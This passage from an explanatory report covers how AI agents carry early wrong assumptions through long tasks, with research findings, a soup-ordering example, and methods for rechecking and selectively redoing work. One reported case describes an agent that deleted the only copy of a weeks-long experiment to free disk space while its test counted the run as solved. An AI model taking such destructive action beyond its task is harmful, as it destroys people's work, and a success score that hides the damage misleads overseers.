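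Human annotators marked a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so the study probably leaves out some reasonable guesses that turned out badly. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes into **root faults**, which are new errors, and **cascades**, which follow from earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, but only 35% of faulty actions were root faults, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. Root faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A second model's sorting agreed only moderately well with the first, so the exact shares are uncertain.

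In 46% of the failed runs, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning. A developer who fixes only the most common errors may therefore be fixing the effects of earlier mistakes. However, about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point to trace the failure back to.

The last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, so a reviewer who reads only the end of such a run will usually see nothing wrong. The figure is less surprising given that most steps in these runs were correct.

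Whether an agent recovered depended largely on the feedback it got from its environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary because it rests on smaller samples. The soup agent is worse off than the software agents because a shop's website doesn't return an error when someone buys too few lentils.

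Finding the first fault is difficult even with the whole record available. The best of six large models identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on labelled runs, and it did better than the large ones. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench (biology).

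Part of this gain came from having several attempts to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench when it chose in place of Scout. In these tests, Scout also didn't repair any runs. It picked the most promising finished one, which is little use when an agent can act only once, as when ordering dinner. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could stop an agent at its first mistake, but they didn't test this.

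### Why an early assumption survives

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why agents don't return to their early assumptions. They sorted failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven categories: environment, instructions, false assumptions, planning, forgetting, memory limits and accumulated errors. An agent makes a **false assumption** when it treats a familiar pattern as a fact without checking it. For example, a database agent assumed that every table had a "created_at" column and kept writing queries that used it.

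According to this account, an agent in a long task commits to an assumption early, reuses it many times, and then treats later results as confirmation instead of as a reason to check. The soup agent might do this when it sees a total of £11.40, a believable price for a dinner for four. The explanation fits the examples, but the study didn't test it by changing an assumption and observing what followed.

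The categories also separate failures that are one problem for the purposes of this report. When a user asked for "churned users" without defining the term, the agent's guess counted as an instruction failure. When an agent forgot to exclude deleted records from one table and then built every later figure on that table, the failure counted as accumulated error. The soup mistake could belong in all three categories. False assumptions, under this narrow definition, were a minority of the failures, since they made up only 27.5% even when combined with forgetting and memory limits.

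In simulated robot tasks, versions of GPT-5 succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 7% on the longest. Success fell much faster than it would have if each added part had carried the same independent risk. In that case, the drop would have taken about 34 parts, and the robot had only three cubes to move. The models are now old, so the rates themselves may no longer apply.

Search agents can carry an unresolved ambiguity from one step to the next. If a question's description fits two films and the agent picks the wrong one, it can correctly find that film's director and the director's birthplace and still give the wrong answer. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a test called DiscoBench from 211 such multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, each with one to three ambiguous points. A simulated user could supply a clue at each point.

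The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 63.6% of the intermediate steps but answered only 43.1% of the questions correctly. Some gap is expected because one failed step is enough to make an answer wrong, but ambiguity caused most of the errors. Removing the ambiguity raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 40.8% to 81.0%.

At the ambiguous points, what the agents did made a large difference:

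| What the agent did | Passed the ambiguous point |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little or no searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

The test itself partly explains the advantage of asking, since the simulated user always had a clue that resolved the ambiguity. The difference between the two kinds of guessing is small, and agents may have searched more when the ambiguity was harder, but the extra searching clearly didn't make up for the missing answer. Tao and colleagues also found that agents often noticed a factual error in a question more easily than a description that fitted several things. A factual error conflicts with what the agent finds, but if two films fit the description, nothing contradicts the one it picked. Similarly, a recipe for four won't contradict an agent's assumption that four people are coming.

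### When the right answer arrives late

An old guess can also affect the work after the user has supplied the correct information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The instructions were for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and captioning tables. For example, a request for a playlist began with its total length, and later messages gave the artists and the number of minutes for each.

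When 15 models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation, their average performance was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Giving all the pieces in one message lowered performance by only about 5%, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Laban and colleagues scored each model on its best attempt at any point in the conversation, which if anything favoured the gradual version. The models' best results fell only modestly, but the difference between their good and bad runs more than doubled.

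The models tended to offer a full solution too early, inventing the missing details. When new information came in, they still relied on that solution, and their answers grew longer as they patched it.

Another experiment separates the effect of missing information from that of the earlier conversation. After giving the last piece of information, the simulated user sent one more message that repeated every piece.

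| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One at a time, with all pieces repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One at a time, with earlier pieces repeated every time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The final message in the third row gave the models everything they had in the first row, yet they scored 14 and 18 points lower. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which included their own wrong attempts.

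Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. These results are from early 2026, so they don't cover the latest models, and the users were again simulated.

If the user tells the soup agent "ten, not four", the agent might therefore increase the lentils and leave the 3-litre pot in the plan. The researchers recommend that the user ask the model to summarise all the requests so far, then start a new conversation from the summary. An agent could do the same by writing out the corrected request and making a new plan without the old one in its context. This works well for a cooking plan, which takes seconds to rewrite, but it is wasteful after hours of work and can't cancel an order the agent has already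 placed.

### Keeping a list of assumptions

An agent can contain a wrong guess more selectively in four steps:

1. Write down each assumption and the steps that depend on it.
2. Recheck the relevant assumptions before any action that is hard to undo.
3. Look for fresh evidence that could show an assumption to be wrong.
4. After a correction, redo only the steps that depended on the assumption.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on agents that write research reports or use stored memories. No published experiment appears to have tested all four steps together on agents that fill gaps in instructions.

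*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979, which stored the reasons for each belief and revised the belief when its reasons changed. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes Johan de Kleer's 1986 version, which labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it. These labels let a program switch between assuming four guests and assuming ten without working everything out again.

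For the soup, the list could be short:

| Assumption | Basis | What depends on it | Recheck before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four guests | A common recipe size | Amounts, pot, heating time, order | Paying |
| No allergies | The user checked with four people | Stock, bread | Paying, and whenever the guest list changes |
| Brown lentils | Common in soups like this | Item ordered, simmering time | Paying |
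| Smooth soup | "Blend" on the card | Blending | Cooking |

Recording reasons can save work as well as prevent errors. In the main test in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents that recorded what each verdict was based on were nearly as safe as agents that rechecked everything, and they made 37% fewer verification calls. This only helps with reasons the agent records, and an agent that never noticed it had assumed four guests won't record that assumption.

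### Rechecking before it is too late

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, built a system that checks a research agent's conclusions before the agent relies on them. It keeps a graph of the agent's sources, assumptions, conclusions and drafts. When the agent is about to accept a conclusion, the system estimates how hard it would be to reverse, on a scale from 0 to 1. This depends on how far the conclusion narrows the alternatives, how much contrary evidence it sets aside and how much later work would need redoing. One version of the rule then calculates:

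*risk = difficulty of reversing × (1 − chance that later work would expose an error)*

The system blocks the conclusion if the risk reaches a threshold, which was 0.35 in the experiments. For example, a conclusion with a difficulty of 0.6 and a 50% chance of exposure has a risk of 0.30 and goes through. If the chance of exposure is only 20%, the risk is 0.48 and the agent has to keep looking.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. Any system that delays its conclusions scores better on this measure, because less evidence remains to overturn them. The finished reports are a better measure. They contained 3.6 percentage points more of the expected findings, averaged over four models, and were slightly more precise. The runs took 14% longer.

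Before an agent could use the rule for purchases, the rule would need to change so that only evidence likely to turn up before the delivery lowers the risk. Ten people arriving on Saturday would certainly expose the error, but by then the agent could do nothing about it.

There is little direct evidence about rechecking assumptions before taking actions with real side effects. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a memory system that can hold back an action if its premises have changed, but this version of the paper doesn't evaluate the system's decisions about actions. ProvenanceGuard, described earlier, traces each value to its source but doesn't keep a list of assumptions that may be out of date.

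One run that Rahman and colleagues examined shows what such a check might prevent. An agent ran out of disk space while building a program, so it deleted the largest folder. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The test still scored the run as solved. With the check, the agent would have had to write down the assumption "nobody needs this folder" and look for evidence of it before deleting the folder.

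To detect a wrong guess, an agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on that guess. Comparing the order with the shopping list can't reveal a wrong number of guests, because the agent based both on that number. The names on a calendar invitation could reveal the error, as could a message in which the user mentions borrowing six chairs. DeepRewind specifies in advance what sort of evidence would overturn a conclusion and monitors for it. The soup agent could do the same by noting that any new message about Saturday might change the number of guests.

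### Redoing only what changed

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested selective redoing on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, an agent had already acted on a faulty memory, which was identified for the repair system. The system followed recorded links from that memory to everything that had used it. It kept affected results that a sound source also supported, withdrew the rest, and reran only the steps needed for a new answer.

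Selective redoing produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. The difference is 12 cases. It also used 41.8% fewer model calls and kept all the sound memories. But when the agent reused its repaired memory, the old error came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

Some of these errors may have returned because the system could keep a memory derived from the faulty one unless the derived memory repeated a specific detail, such as a number or a date. If the soup agent had stored "This household gives small dinner parties", that note could survive the correction and affect the next order. The test for independent support was also lenient, so a travel plan with a destination and a budget would survive if a sound source supported only the destination.

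Redoing only the affected steps requires an accurate record of which steps depend on which. Wang, Yu and colleagues relied on software that logs these links as the agent works. In *PACMI* (2026), a similar system for stored memories, human annotators supplied them. A missing link leaves an error in place, while a false one causes unnecessary work. *CausalFlow* (2026) avoids missing links by treating each step as dependent on all the steps before it, so changing one step means rerunning everything after it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a compromise from databases, which is to withdraw everything that might be affected and then restore whatever still has support.

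Suppose the agent has ordered for four, and on Thursday the soup user writes, "There are ten of us, by the way." The agent should recalculate the amounts and heating time, reconsider the pot, and ask about the new guests' allergies. It can keep the simmering time, the test for softness and the delivery address.

The order needs different treatment, because running that step again with the corrected amounts would buy food for ten on top of the food for four. If it is too late to change the first order, the agent should buy only the difference, which is 375 g of lentils, 5 carrots, 1.65 litres of stock and more bread. This is a **compensating action**, a new action that makes up for one the agent can't undo. The second order needs a delivery slot before Saturday's dinner and must cost no more than the £28.60 left of the user's £40 limit. If the shop has no slots left, the agent should tell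 the user straight away, while there is still time to buy the food in person.
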